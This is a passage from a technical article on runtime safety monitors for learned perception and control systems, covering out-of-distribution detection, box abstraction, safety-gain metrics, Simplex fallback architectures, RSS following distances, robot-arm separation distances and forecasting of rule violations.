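The term S⁻¹ gives little weight to deviations in directions where training images vary widely, and a lot of weight where they hardly vary. The method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points and that these clouds have similar shapes, which is often untrue of deep networks.

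*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) compares such scores on standard image collections. It reports the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. On unfamiliar photographs that resembled the familiar ones, Mahalanobis distance reached 55.4% with a conventional network and softmax confidence reached 76.0%. With a vision transformer, a newer type of network, Mahalanobis distance reached 79.0% and softmax confidence 73.5%. A developer who replaces the network therefore has to retest the monitor and may have to replace it too.

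Box abstraction also uses hidden values but makes weaker assumptions about their shape. Engineers run the training images through the network and record the lowest value L and the highest value U of each chosen neuron. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. A single box around all the training images would contain a great deal of empty space, so engineers divide the images of each class into clusters and fit a box to each cluster. In operation, the monitor accepts an output if some box c for the predicted class satisfies

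L꜀ᵢ ≤ zᵢ(x) ≤ U꜀ᵢ for every neuron i

Suppose one neuron ranges from 0.2 to 1.4 and another from 3 to 5 in one cluster of cyclist images. A new image labelled "cyclist" with values of 0.9 and 6.1 falls outside this box, so the monitor rejects it unless another cyclist box contains it. Yahiaoui and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no decision with a count of the neurons that fall outside their ranges in the best-fitting box. In tests on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, scoring the test images added 0.8 seconds to the 4 seconds the network needed.

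The choice of neurons also affects which images a monitor can detect. When Yahiaoui and colleagues added values from earlier layers on CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 83.5% to 90.0% for clearly different images but fell from 79.6% to 77.1% for similar-looking ones. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which similar images share, so the additional ranges mostly add noise. An engineer may therefore have to choose between detecting a damaged camera and detecting an unusual vehicle that looks much like a familiar one.

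Other OMS monitors compare several outputs. An ensemble runs several networks on the same image and treats disagreement between them as a warning. A consistency monitor checks whether an object has a plausible size and whether it changes label or disappears from one frame to the next. Such a check could have flagged the changing labels in Tempe. Consistency rules are usually specific to one application, and someone who knows the application has to write them.

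### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Researchers have often judged these detectors by how well they separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that monitors should be judged on whether they detect wrong outputs. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct, which differs from the set of familiar inputs. A network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly, so rejecting that image would interrupt the machine unnecessarily. It may also get a familiar image wrong, and a monitor that checks only for unfamiliar inputs will miss the error.

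There is also no clear point at which an input becomes unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Their network labelled 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. Any brightness cut-off for unfamiliar images would be arbitrary, but anyone with the correct labels can count the network's errors.

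To measure how much the difference matters, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. They could do this because they had put together the 27 test sets themselves and knew where each image came from. Each set combined ordinary test images with new kinds of objects, altered images or deliberate attacks. New kinds of objects suit an OOD detector best, because the network cannot label them correctly. Even on those sets, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the two networks' errors, and it missed more on altered images and attacks.

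These percentages depend on the mix of images. A car on its usual roads encounters mostly familiar scenes, so a larger share of its errors would come from familiar inputs than in a test set with many strange images. A perfect OOD detector would probably miss more than 7% of errors on those roads.

OOD detection is still worthwhile because a network's correct answer on an input unlike its training data gives little reason to expect the next such answer to be correct. Engineers can also build an OOD monitor without knowing the correct output for every input. But a developer who tests only how well monitors detect unfamiliar inputs may choose the wrong monitor. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, box abstraction clearly caught the largest share of errors, but the OOD test did not show this.

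The argument also led them to leave misclassified training images out when fitting the boxes. One of their networks mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to lie far from the others and stretch the boxes. Excluding such images took almost no extra effort and gave a small improvement, raising the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. About 68% of rejections were justified either way.

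### What a monitor gains and costs

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three metrics for judging a monitor by its effect on the system. In the simple form that Dario and colleagues use, with n inputs,

safety gain = wrong outputs rejected / n

residual hazard = wrong outputs accepted / n

availability cost = correct outputs rejected / n

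Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the error rate the system would have without a monitor. A monitor that rejects everything has a residual hazard of zero, but its availability cost is high because the system has become useless.

Dario and colleagues applied these metrics to a small runway detector and 2,212 synthetic test images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. They counted an image as correct only if the detector found every runway, made no false detections, and drew each rectangle with at least 70% overlap with the true one (the shared area divided by the combined area). By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The OMS monitor used box abstraction on the detector's last layer, fitted only to correct detections, as Guérin and colleagues recommend.

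The last column of the table divides the residual hazard by the share of images accepted. Dario and colleagues do not report these values, which are calculated from the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
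| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors reject nearly half of the detector's errors, but they also reject many correct results, so the error rate among the images that the aircraft would use falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. For every 1,000 images, the detector gets 202 wrong and 798 right. The monitors reject 97 of the wrong ones and 311 of the right ones, which leaves 592 accepted images, 105 of them wrong. Rejecting 408 images at random would have removed about 82 errors, only about 15 fewer than the monitors removed.

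The safety gains of the three monitors nearly add up when they work together, and Dario and colleagues conclude from this that the three kinds complement each other. But random rejections would add up in much the same way. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two removed another 23 errors and 108 correct outputs per 1,000 images. About 17.6% of these additional rejections were errors, the same rate as among the images that the other two monitors had accepted, so the OOD monitor did no better than chance on these ordinary images. The OMS monitor was the most selective, with errors making up 38% of its rejections, but it still missed four errors out of five.

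The availability cost somewhat overstates how much the ODD monitor reduces availability. The monitor rejects about a fifth of the test images. These images lie outside the permitted landing path, where the system is not meant to work under its specification, so an aircraft on a proper approach would not trigger the rejections. The metrics also treat each image separately, although a landing system receives a stream of images and could perhaps do without a few of them.

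### Corrupted images

The OOD monitor did much better when Dario and colleagues corrupted the same images. They applied five kinds of corruption, including fog, Gaussian noise (random speckle) and a frosted-glass effect, at three strengths. They left out the ODD monitor because corrupting the images did not change the aircraft's recorded position and attitude. The table shows some of the results as shares of all images.

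| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | OOD: errors caught | OOD: correct outputs rejected | OMS: errors caught | OMS: correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, strong | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.204 | 0.098 |
| Fog, strong | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Frosted glass, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

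Under strong noise, the OOD monitor caught every error by rejecting every image, which is sensible when the detector is wrong on four out of five. But in strong fog the detector was still right on 71% of the images, and the monitor rejected about 94% of those correct outputs. Dario and colleagues find such rejection rates acceptable because these corruptions are rare in practice. That may be true of a broken camera, but it would be a weak justification for a car that stopped whenever there was fog.

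The OOD monitor failed in the opposite way on the frosted-glass effect. At medium strength, the effect nearly doubled the detector's error rate, yet the monitor rejected 19% of the images, about the same share as for unaltered images. Apparently the blur did not change the four properties enough to cause more rejections.

The OMS monitor failed badly under noise. At the highest noise level, it caught 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the correct outputs, which is worse than rejecting images at random. One likely reason is that it checks the hidden values for each runway the detector finds, so it has nothing to check when the detector finds none. Dario and colleagues recommend running the OOD monitor first to remove clearly corrupted images, then using the OMS monitor on the rest.

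They write that, with current monitors, the system's availability is still "insufficient for deployment in safety-critical systems". Their monitors were deliberately simple, and more advanced ones might perform considerably better, but they expect the loss of availability to remain a major open problem for all three kinds of monitor.

### Monitors that people can read

An alarm is more useful when an engineer can see what caused it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that shows this for a network that locates runway corners. They broke the network's hidden values down into combinations of 512 recurring patterns. Some patterns appeared about equally often in images from two simulators and two satellite services, and those the researchers inspected corresponded to things like runway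 markings and tarmac edges. Others appeared mainly in images from one or two of the sources and reflected image style. About 82% of the weight in the network's final calculation fell on the shared patterns.

The monitor records aⱼ = 1 if pattern j is present in an image and 0 if it is absent, and computes

p = σ(b + Σⱼ βⱼaⱼ), with b ≤ 0 and every βⱼ ≥ 0

Here σ turns any number into a probability. The monitor rejects an image by default because b cannot be positive, and each pattern it finds can only count towards acceptance. With just 34 patterns, it reached an AUROC of 96%. It can also list the expected patterns that were missing.

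Valentin and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope monitoring, but they use the term differently from Guérin and colleagues. They tested whether the monitor could tell images containing a runway from images cropped so that all four runway corners were outside the frame. This is much easier than detecting when the network has misplaced the corners of a visible runway. The 96% is therefore weak evidence of how many real errors the monitor would catch.

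Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tested a readable monitor on road images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset. They recorded the weather, road type, time of day and image quality for each image, and whether an object detector had missed anything. An algorithm sorted these conditions into ten groups, each with a typical example, and learned a rule for each group. Detection was reliable in eight groups and unreliable in the other two, which were city streets on clear nights and city streets on overcast days, both with particular values of brightness and contrast. Salvi and colleagues excluded these two groups from the ODD, turning their analysis of the detector's errors into limits that an ODD monitor can check.

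The method did much worse as a runtime monitor. Inside the new ODD it had an availability cost of only 0.014, but it caught about 4% of the images with missed objects. A decision tree, a simple learned set of yes-or-no questions, had a safety gain of 0.193 and an availability cost of 0.206. A monitor that raised alarms at random scored 0.202 and 0.236, so the tree had learned very little. Small differences between these scores are not meaningful, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but the published sums range from 0.40 to 0.47.

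Salvi and colleagues also did a separate count of the misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. Their readable monitor caught none of them. A neural-network monitor caught about 85%, but only by unnecessarily rejecting 77% of all images. The researchers argue that a monitor can add little when the ODD is well chosen, and dangerous misses did occur in only about 0.5% of the images. That is roughly 11 images, too few for a firm conclusion, but the result does not support their claim that the readable monitor makes the system safer.

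A single dangerous missed detection does not necessarily cause a crash. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes a scenario in which the tracking software remembers a car through eight missed detections and loses it at the ninth, and a crash follows after five more. The survey therefore favours testing the monitor as part of the whole system. Researchers can run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, and count the dangerous events it prevented and the unnecessary interventions it caused. This also tests the system's response to an alarm, which scores for single images do not measure.

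### What practitioners found difficult

Engineers in industry had described several of these problems earlier. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people connected with five companies, including a carmaker, a developer of automated driving and a maker of industrial cameras. Two were academic researchers who had previously worked in industry. The sample was small but included safety managers and requirements engineers as well as developers.

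Four interviewees said that they could not see inside the models they had to monitor. When a model went wrong, they could not tell whether it had misclassified an object or planned badly, so they could not predict how it would fail. The reason was sometimes commercial; one function developer said that the network came from a supplier who did not want to reveal the details. Lack of access limits the choice of monitor, because box abstraction and Mahalanobis distance both need values from the network's hidden layers. A company without those values can still check operating conditions, images and outputs.

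Five interviewees had trouble deciding what a monitor should check. They did not know what confidence score would show that a classification was correct, or how confidence related to what could go wrong. The energy score does not solve this problem, because someone still has to choose a threshold and show what it means for safety. Heyn and colleagues recommend relating confidence to measured performance before relying on it in a monitor.

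Interviewees also worried about computing overhead. A car's computer has little spare capacity, so a monitor must use little memory and processing time, or run on a separate device. One interviewee added that running every detection through a second check rejects some correct ones, which reduces availability. An ensemble multiplies the computing load because it runs several networks on every image, while box abstraction adds only a set of comparisons to a calculation the car already performs.

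Another interviewee objected to making the monitor responsible for safety when nobody could show that the model was safe, and thought safety should come from both together. The runway results support that objection, since even three monitors accepted about half of the detector's errors. Naveed and colleagues found in 2025 that the literature on monitoring still often overlooks the challenges practitioners face.

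## Monitors that check behaviour against rules and trigger a fallback

A perception error is dangerous only if it leads the machine to do something dangerous. *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes an animal crossing the road for a pedestrian and stops. A perception monitor should treat this as an error, even though the car was right to stop. A behaviour monitor instead checks the machine's movement against rules, such as a minimum distance from the car ahead, and starts a fallback when the machine breaks a rule or is about to break one.

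### From a rule to a margin

In runtime verification, engineers write a rule in a formal language, and a program checks it against the stream of measurements while the machine runs. "Keep a safe distance" is too vague for a program, so the engineers have to decide which distance they mean, how large it must be and when the rule applies. For quantities that vary continuously, they often use signal temporal logic, which goes back to work by Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic in 2004. If x(t) is the distance to the nearest object at time t, the rule "always keep the distance above d" is

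G (x(t) > d)

The operator G stands for "globally", meaning at every moment, and F stands for "eventually" and can have a time limit. The formula G (x(t) < d → F[0, 0.5] braking) requires the car to brake within half a second whenever the distance x(t) falls below d.

A yes-or-no answer would treat a near miss and a wide berth alike, so engineers also compute a robustness value. For the distance rule, this is the smallest margin over time:

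r = minₜ (x(t) − d)

Suppose the minimum distance d is 30 m and four successive readings are 38, 33, 31.5 and 34 m. The margins are 8, 3, 1.5 and 4 m, so the robustness r is the smallest of these, 1.5 m. A negative value would mean that the car had broken the rule. Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas (2009) developed this measure for temporal logic and showed that it also gives a tolerance for error. In this example, the car kept the rule even if every reading was wrong by up to 1.5 m.

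A monitor cannot confirm an "always" rule during a journey, because the car might still break it later. It can only report a violation, and by then it may be too late to act. Engineers can deal with this by setting d large enough to leave room for a response, or by forecasting r.

### Replacing the controller or correcting its commands

The Simplex architecture, introduced by the computer scientist Lui Sha, pairs a complex controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simple one that they can. A monitor decides which of them controls the machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that the two controllers need not offer the same functions. For a warehouse robot, a simple controller that can only brake may be enough.

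The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still bring the machine back to a stable state. The states from which it can do so form its region of attraction. A controller that balances a pendulum upright, for example, can correct a slight lean but not a near fall. Mathematical methods usually prove recovery for only part of the true region, and the complex controller has to keep the machine inside that part. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) identifies this restriction as the main limit on how freely a Simplex system can operate.

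In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a small rover that a neural network steered along a 20-metre course through corridors. The monitor and the safe controller ran in an isolated part of the same computer, without internet access. The monitor reduced each lidar scan to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees on each side. As an obstacle came closer, the safe controller limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. When someone threw a cardboard box into its path, the rover triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. The researchers also doubled the network's speed commands to simulate an attack. The safe controller reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover still finished the course.

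These demonstrations did not measure how often the system works. The researchers also kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a two-metre-wide corridor.

Control barrier functions interfere less with the complex controller. Engineers define a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside a safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. A command is acceptable if

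dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all. At every time step, an optimisation program finds the acceptable command closest to the one that the complex controller requested.

Suppose a robot must stay at least a metre from a wall, and h is the distance it has left before that limit. If the robot drives straight at the wall at speed v, h falls at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α at 0.5 per second and 10 m left, the speed limit is 5 m/s. A request for 4 m/s goes through unchanged, but a request for 8 m/s is reduced to 5 m/s. With 2 m left, the speed limit is 1 m/s. A real vehicle cannot change speed instantly, so h must also account for its braking distance. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model of how the vehicle responds, and a model fitted on dry asphalt would be wrong on ice.

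Jäger and colleagues say the drawbacks of such safety filters include the online optimisation and chattering, in which the command jumps rapidly back and forth. Simplex avoids the optimisation but loses all of the complex controller's performance whenever it switches.

### A safe distance between two cars

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed a widely discussed set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They point out that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, since a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot escape another car that swerves into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, given reasonable assumptions about what other drivers do.

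For two cars travelling in the same direction, RSS assumes that the lead car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate B. The rear car accelerates at rate a throughout its response time t and then brakes at a rate of at least b. If v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ that of the lead car, the minimum safe gap is

d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)²/2b − v₂²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 3 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and lead-car braking of 8 m/s².

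| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car during its response time | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 10.4 m |
| Rear car braking from 21.5 m/s | 21.5² / (2 × 4) | 57.8 m |
| Lead car braking from 20 m/s | 20² / (2 × 8) | 25.0 m |
| Minimum gap | 10.4 + 57.8 − 25.0 | 43.2 m |

The proof has two steps. The first shows that once the lead car is slower, it remains slower, because it brakes harder. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or after both cars have stopped, and the formula keeps it from falling below zero in either case. The second step extends this to a whole journey. The gap must fall below d before the rear car can hit the lead car, and from that moment RSS requires the rear car to respond as the formula assumes. Once stopped, the rear car must not start again while the gap is still too small. A car can apply the rule separately to each vehicle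 around it and obey the strictest resulting limit on acceleration, which keeps the computation small.

The result depends heavily on the assumed values. If the rear car can also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the minimum gap drops to about 14 m. If it must assume the lead car can stop instantly, the gap grows to 68 m, and other drivers would keep cutting into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what a driver may assume about everyone else. The proof does not hold if the lead car brakes harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a separate formal verification of RSS, in which researchers proved the general rules safe and derived specific controllers from them. This verification makes an algebra mistake unlikely, but it cannot show that the assumed braking rates are right for a wet road.

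### A safe distance between a worker and a robot arm

Industrial robots use a similar calculation. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people, defines a protective separation distance at which the robot must slow down or stop:

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* replaces the first three terms with speeds and times. In the example below, a worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the worker at 1 m/s. The sensor and control system take 0.2 s to react, and the arm takes another 0.3 s to stop. The values for C and Z_d are also illustrative.

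| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | Worker's movement until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m |
| Sᵣ | Arm's movement before it begins to brake | 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 m |
| Sₛ | Arm's movement while braking, at half its initial speed on average | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | Allowance for how far a person can reach | 0.20 m |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the worker's position | 0.05 m |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the arm's position, typically 0.1 mm | about 0 |
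| S | Protective separation distance | 1.40 m |

More than half of the distance comes from the worker's movement, which the robot cannot control. Slowing the arm still shortens the distance, because a slower arm stops sooner. At 0.25 m/s with a stopping time of 0.075 s, the distance falls to about 0.75 m, so a robot that slows early enough can keep working much closer to people.

Every stop interrupts production, so there is pressure to shrink the distance. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* leaves out the stopping term Sₛ because its framework is meant to avoid stops. In the example, this would shorten the distance by 15 cm, which the arm would need if it ever had to stop. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* instead distinguishes people from machines, such as delivery vehicles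 or other robots that may enter the workspace, so that the arm can work more efficiently. This distinction is then critical to safety, because mistaking a worker for a vehicle could remove the protection altogether.

### The time budget

Both formulas allow for the time the machine needs to respond. A monitor is useful only if sensing, detection, decision and fallback all finish before the hazard arrives:

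t(sensing) + t(detection) + t(decision) + t(fallback) < t(hazard)

For a car, this calculation is easier in metres. Suppose a car at 20 m/s first has a clear view of a stationary obstacle from 60 m away. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 50 m, which leaves 10 m, or half a second, for everything before the brakes take hold. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 25 m and leaves 1.75 seconds.

Confirming an alarm before acting on it uses up this time. If a lidar scans ten times a second and the monitor waits for three consecutive detections instead of one, the response time grows by 0.2 s. In the RSS example, this raises the minimum gap from 43 to 51 m. A one-second delay, like the one in Uber's test car, would raise it to 83 m, nearly double the original gap.

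This calculation needs worst-case computing times, not averages. According to the deep-learning framework for robot arms, two general standards for safety-related control systems, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508, require worst-case execution times. These are hard to establish for neural networks because, as Nesti and colleagues explain, graphics processors are designed for good average speed and can have highly variable delays. A late answer can itself trigger the switch to a safe controller. More thorough checks also take longer. A monitor can decide when to switch by using reachability analysis, which computes all the states that a machine could reach within the next few seconds, but only if the computation finishes in time.

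Delay and accuracy also have to be considered together. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) compares a small network on board a vehicle, which gives quick but noisy estimates, with a large one in a remote data centre, which is more accurate but slower. Either can be unsafe by itself. In the experiments, a controller that acted on the quick estimate and corrected itself when the better one arrived kept closer to the intended path than a controller using only one of them. Giving more computing power to the estimates that matter most for safety, such as a racing car's sideways position, could also work better than having more computing power in total but distributing it badly. The racing results come from a simulator. A vehicle that relies on a remote computer also needs a plan for losing the connection.

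### Forecasting a violation

A monitor can gain time by predicting that a machine will break a rule, for example by using a model of the mission. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a rover's events against such a model and works out which outcomes are still possible. In the model, detecting dangerous radiation always leads to an aborted mission, so the monitor concluded two events before the abort that the rover would not complete its mission. Over 27 runs, the monitor took an average of 1.84 milliseconds per event. Its predictions hold only if the rover follows the model.

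Physical movement is less predictable, so researchers also train networks to forecast it. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) tests this on an aircraft that taxies along a runway using a camera, in a flight simulator. One rule requires the aircraft to stay within 5 m of the centreline. If e is its distance from the line, the monitor computes

y = |e| − 5

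which is the robustness value with its sign reversed, so zero or more means a violation. The network forecasts y for the next three seconds, roughly the time a person needs to take over a vehicle at 30 mph. It predicts a range of values rather than one. A cautious monitor uses the 99.5th percentile and raises an alarm even when a violation is unlikely.

The table gives results for the best of four networks, on the aircraft and on a simulated car that had to stay within 5 m of the middle of a track.

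| Rule | Forecast used | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position | Median | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Aircraft position | 99.5th percentile | Almost 100% | 92.4% |
| Aircraft heading within 5° | Median | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Aircraft heading within 5° | 99.5th percentile | 93.2% | 30.8% |
| Car position | Median | 62.7% | 88.0% |
| Car position | 99.5th percentile | 98.5% | 60.5% |

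The results for the aircraft's position probably make the monitoring look more effective than it is. In many simulations, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 m from the real one and kept following it. Predicting that such a violation will continue is much easier than predicting that one will start. The heading results are a harder test. The cautious monitor predicted 93% of heading violations, but about seven in ten of its alarms were false.

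The forecast took around 2 milliseconds, while control cycles in comparable vehicles last 10 to 16 milliseconds. But it ran on a data-centre graphics processor, and a vehicle's computer may be slower. The monitor also needs past values of the aircraft's true distance from the centreline. A simulator supplies these exactly, whereas a real aircraft would have to measure its position independently of the network the monitor checks.

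Conformal prediction can give forecasts a statistical guarantee. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) applied it to rules in signal temporal logic. Engineers compare forecasts with what happened in recorded runs and find a bound that the error stays within for, say, 90% of forecasts. If the bound is 2.5 m and the predicted robustness is 4 m, the actual margin will be at least 1.5 m with 90% confidence. The guarantee assumes that new journeys resemble the recorded ones, and 90% is far below what safety engineers require of a car's final safeguard.

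### Checking a plan before the car follows it

A planner produces a path several seconds long, so a monitor can test the path before the car follows it. In *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), a rule-based planner and a learned one each propose a path, and a shared verifier rejects any path on which it predicts an at-fault collision within two seconds. The system scores the remaining paths and picks the best. If the verifier rejects both, the car makes an emergency stop.

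The researchers tested the system in 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a simulation benchmark based on recorded traffic, with the other vehicles reacting to the car.

| Configuration | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|
| Rule-based planner with its own safety check | 25 |
| Learned planner with its own safety check | 25 |
| Both planners without verification | 40 |
| Rule-based planner with the shared verifier | 17 |
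| Learned planner with the shared verifier | 15 |
| Both planners with the shared verifier | 16 |

The reduction in collisions came from verification. Adding a second planner did not reduce them further, but it did help the car make progress. At least one path failed verification in 0.70% of time steps, but both failed in only 0.12%, so when one path failed, the car could usually follow the other instead of braking.

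The drop from 25 to 16 combines two changes. The planners' own checks worked only below 5 m/s and braked at 4.05 m/s², while the shared verifier works at every speed and the emergency stop brakes at 8 m/s². The experiment does not separate the effects of earlier checking and harder braking. Counting only at-fault collisions also favours hard braking, because the car behind would normally get the blame for hitting a car that stopped suddenly.

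Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 remaining collisions and classified ten as unavoidable for any planner, because five scenarios began in or just before a collision and five contained phantom or unstable objects in the recorded data. Two more were the other vehicle's fault. The last four resulted from noisy perception and from the verifier's simple forecast, which assumes that other road users keep the same speed and direction. If the ten unavoidable cases also occurred with the original planners, avoidable collisions fell from about 15 to 6, a larger proportional drop than in the headline figures.

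### When the monitor and the planner share an error

RSS and the Mosaic verifier both check distances to objects that perception has reported. Suppose the car ahead is 35 m away, but perception estimates 60 m. If the minimum gap is 43 m, the monitor computes a margin of 17 m, although the car is 8 m too close. Robustness protects against small measurement errors, but not against one this large or against an object that perception misses.

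Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent sensing systems to be able to detect every object. If each system had a one-in-30,000 chance of a dangerous miss in any hour, both would miss together about once in a billion hours. Multiplying the two probabilities this way is valid only if the systems' errors are independent, and they may not be in heavy rain, which can degrade cameras and lidar at the same time.

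The rover avoided the problem partly by giving its monitor lidar data and no camera images. Perception Simplex applies the same principle to cars. A conventional algorithm, with no learned parts, groups lidar points into obstacles and compares them with what the learned system has found. Its developers can prove that it detects an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 m, the guarantee would cover an obstacle 0.7 m tall from 50 m away, but one 0.3 m tall, such as a person lying in the road, only from 10 m. The car must drive slowly enough to stop within the guaranteed range.

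Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). They recorded a learned driving system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in the lane, as if the system had missed it. The car crashed in all ten runs without the lidar check and in none with it. The check detects only that an obstacle exists, so it would not catch other perception errors, such as mistaking a red light for a green one.

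### When the fallback is dangerous

Perception Simplex has only one fallback, a full stop. When Bansal and colleagues placed the missed obstacle in the next lane, where it was no threat, the car finished its route in only one of ten runs because the lidar check kept stopping it. They then let the check use the lane markings detected by the learned system, so the car only eased off the accelerator for obstacles in the next lane, and it finished seven of ten runs, still without a collision.

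Lane markings improve the fallback, but they make the check depend partly on the component it is supposed to guard against. Bansal and colleagues argue that this adds no new way to fail, because the formal guarantee never covered faulty lane detection. In practice, though, if the learned system misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane boundary, the modified check might only ease off where the original would brake. In another simulator, Bansal and colleagues sent information from the check to the planner about the obstacle the planner had missed. The planner then changed lanes in time to finish 29 of 39 runs.

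The obstacle experiments in the driving simulator had no other traffic, so a needless stop only wasted time, unlike the Waymo's stop near the Golden Gate Bridge. A following-distance rule will not flag the danger from traffic behind, because the rule makes the rear car responsible for the gap.

| Fallback | What must still work | When it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Speed control | Fast traffic close behind |
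| Stop in the lane | Brakes | Motorways, tunnels, railway crossings |
| Pull over | Brakes, steering and perception | Someone is beside or under the car |
| Hand over to a person | An attentive person with several seconds to spare | The warning comes too late |

Gentler fallbacks often need more working equipment. A car with a failed camera can still brake, but it may be unable to check whether the hard shoulder is free. A monitor that detects a fault early leaves more options than one that detects it only when the brakes alone are still reliable.

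Designers can also make sure that a fallback exists before the car needs it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites methods that check whether a fallback is feasible before the car starts a manoeuvre. Such a check could keep a car with a sensor that may be faulty from entering a long tunnel with nowhere to pull over. The framework applies the idea to whole journeys, testing whether a command still lets the car reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A similar check before the ramp might have kept the wrongly routed Waymo off US 101, a freeway where its only fallback was to stop in traffic.

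## Detecting failures of learned robot policies during a task

A robot arm can obey every distance and speed rule and still fold a towel badly. No simple formula defines a proper fold, and each camera image may look normal on its own. Small movement errors can also add up until the robot reaches a position that its training barely covered. Monitors for learned policies therefore track the robot's plans, its internal state and its progress on the task over time.

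The policy that controls the arm is a network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. Engineers often train it to imitate recorded human demonstrations. People do the same task in different ways, so many recent policies are generative, meaning they can produce different movements from the same image. Vision-language-action models also take written instructions and can attempt many tasks. According to *SAFE* (2025), they succeed in up to 80–90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but in only 30–60% of attempts at new ones.

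### Disagreement between successive plans

A policy usually plans several movements at once, carries out the first few and then plans again, so successive plans overlap. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) uses this overlap in Sentinel, an early monitor for generative policies. In one simulated task, pushing a T-shaped block, the policy plans 16 steps ahead and replans after eight, so successive plans share eight steps. While the policy is working well, the two plans should roughly agree on those steps.

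Comparing one old plan with one new plan would be misleading, because the robot may be able to pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right. Sentinel instead draws a batch of plans each time, 256 for the T-shaped block, and compares the two batches. One of its distance measures is

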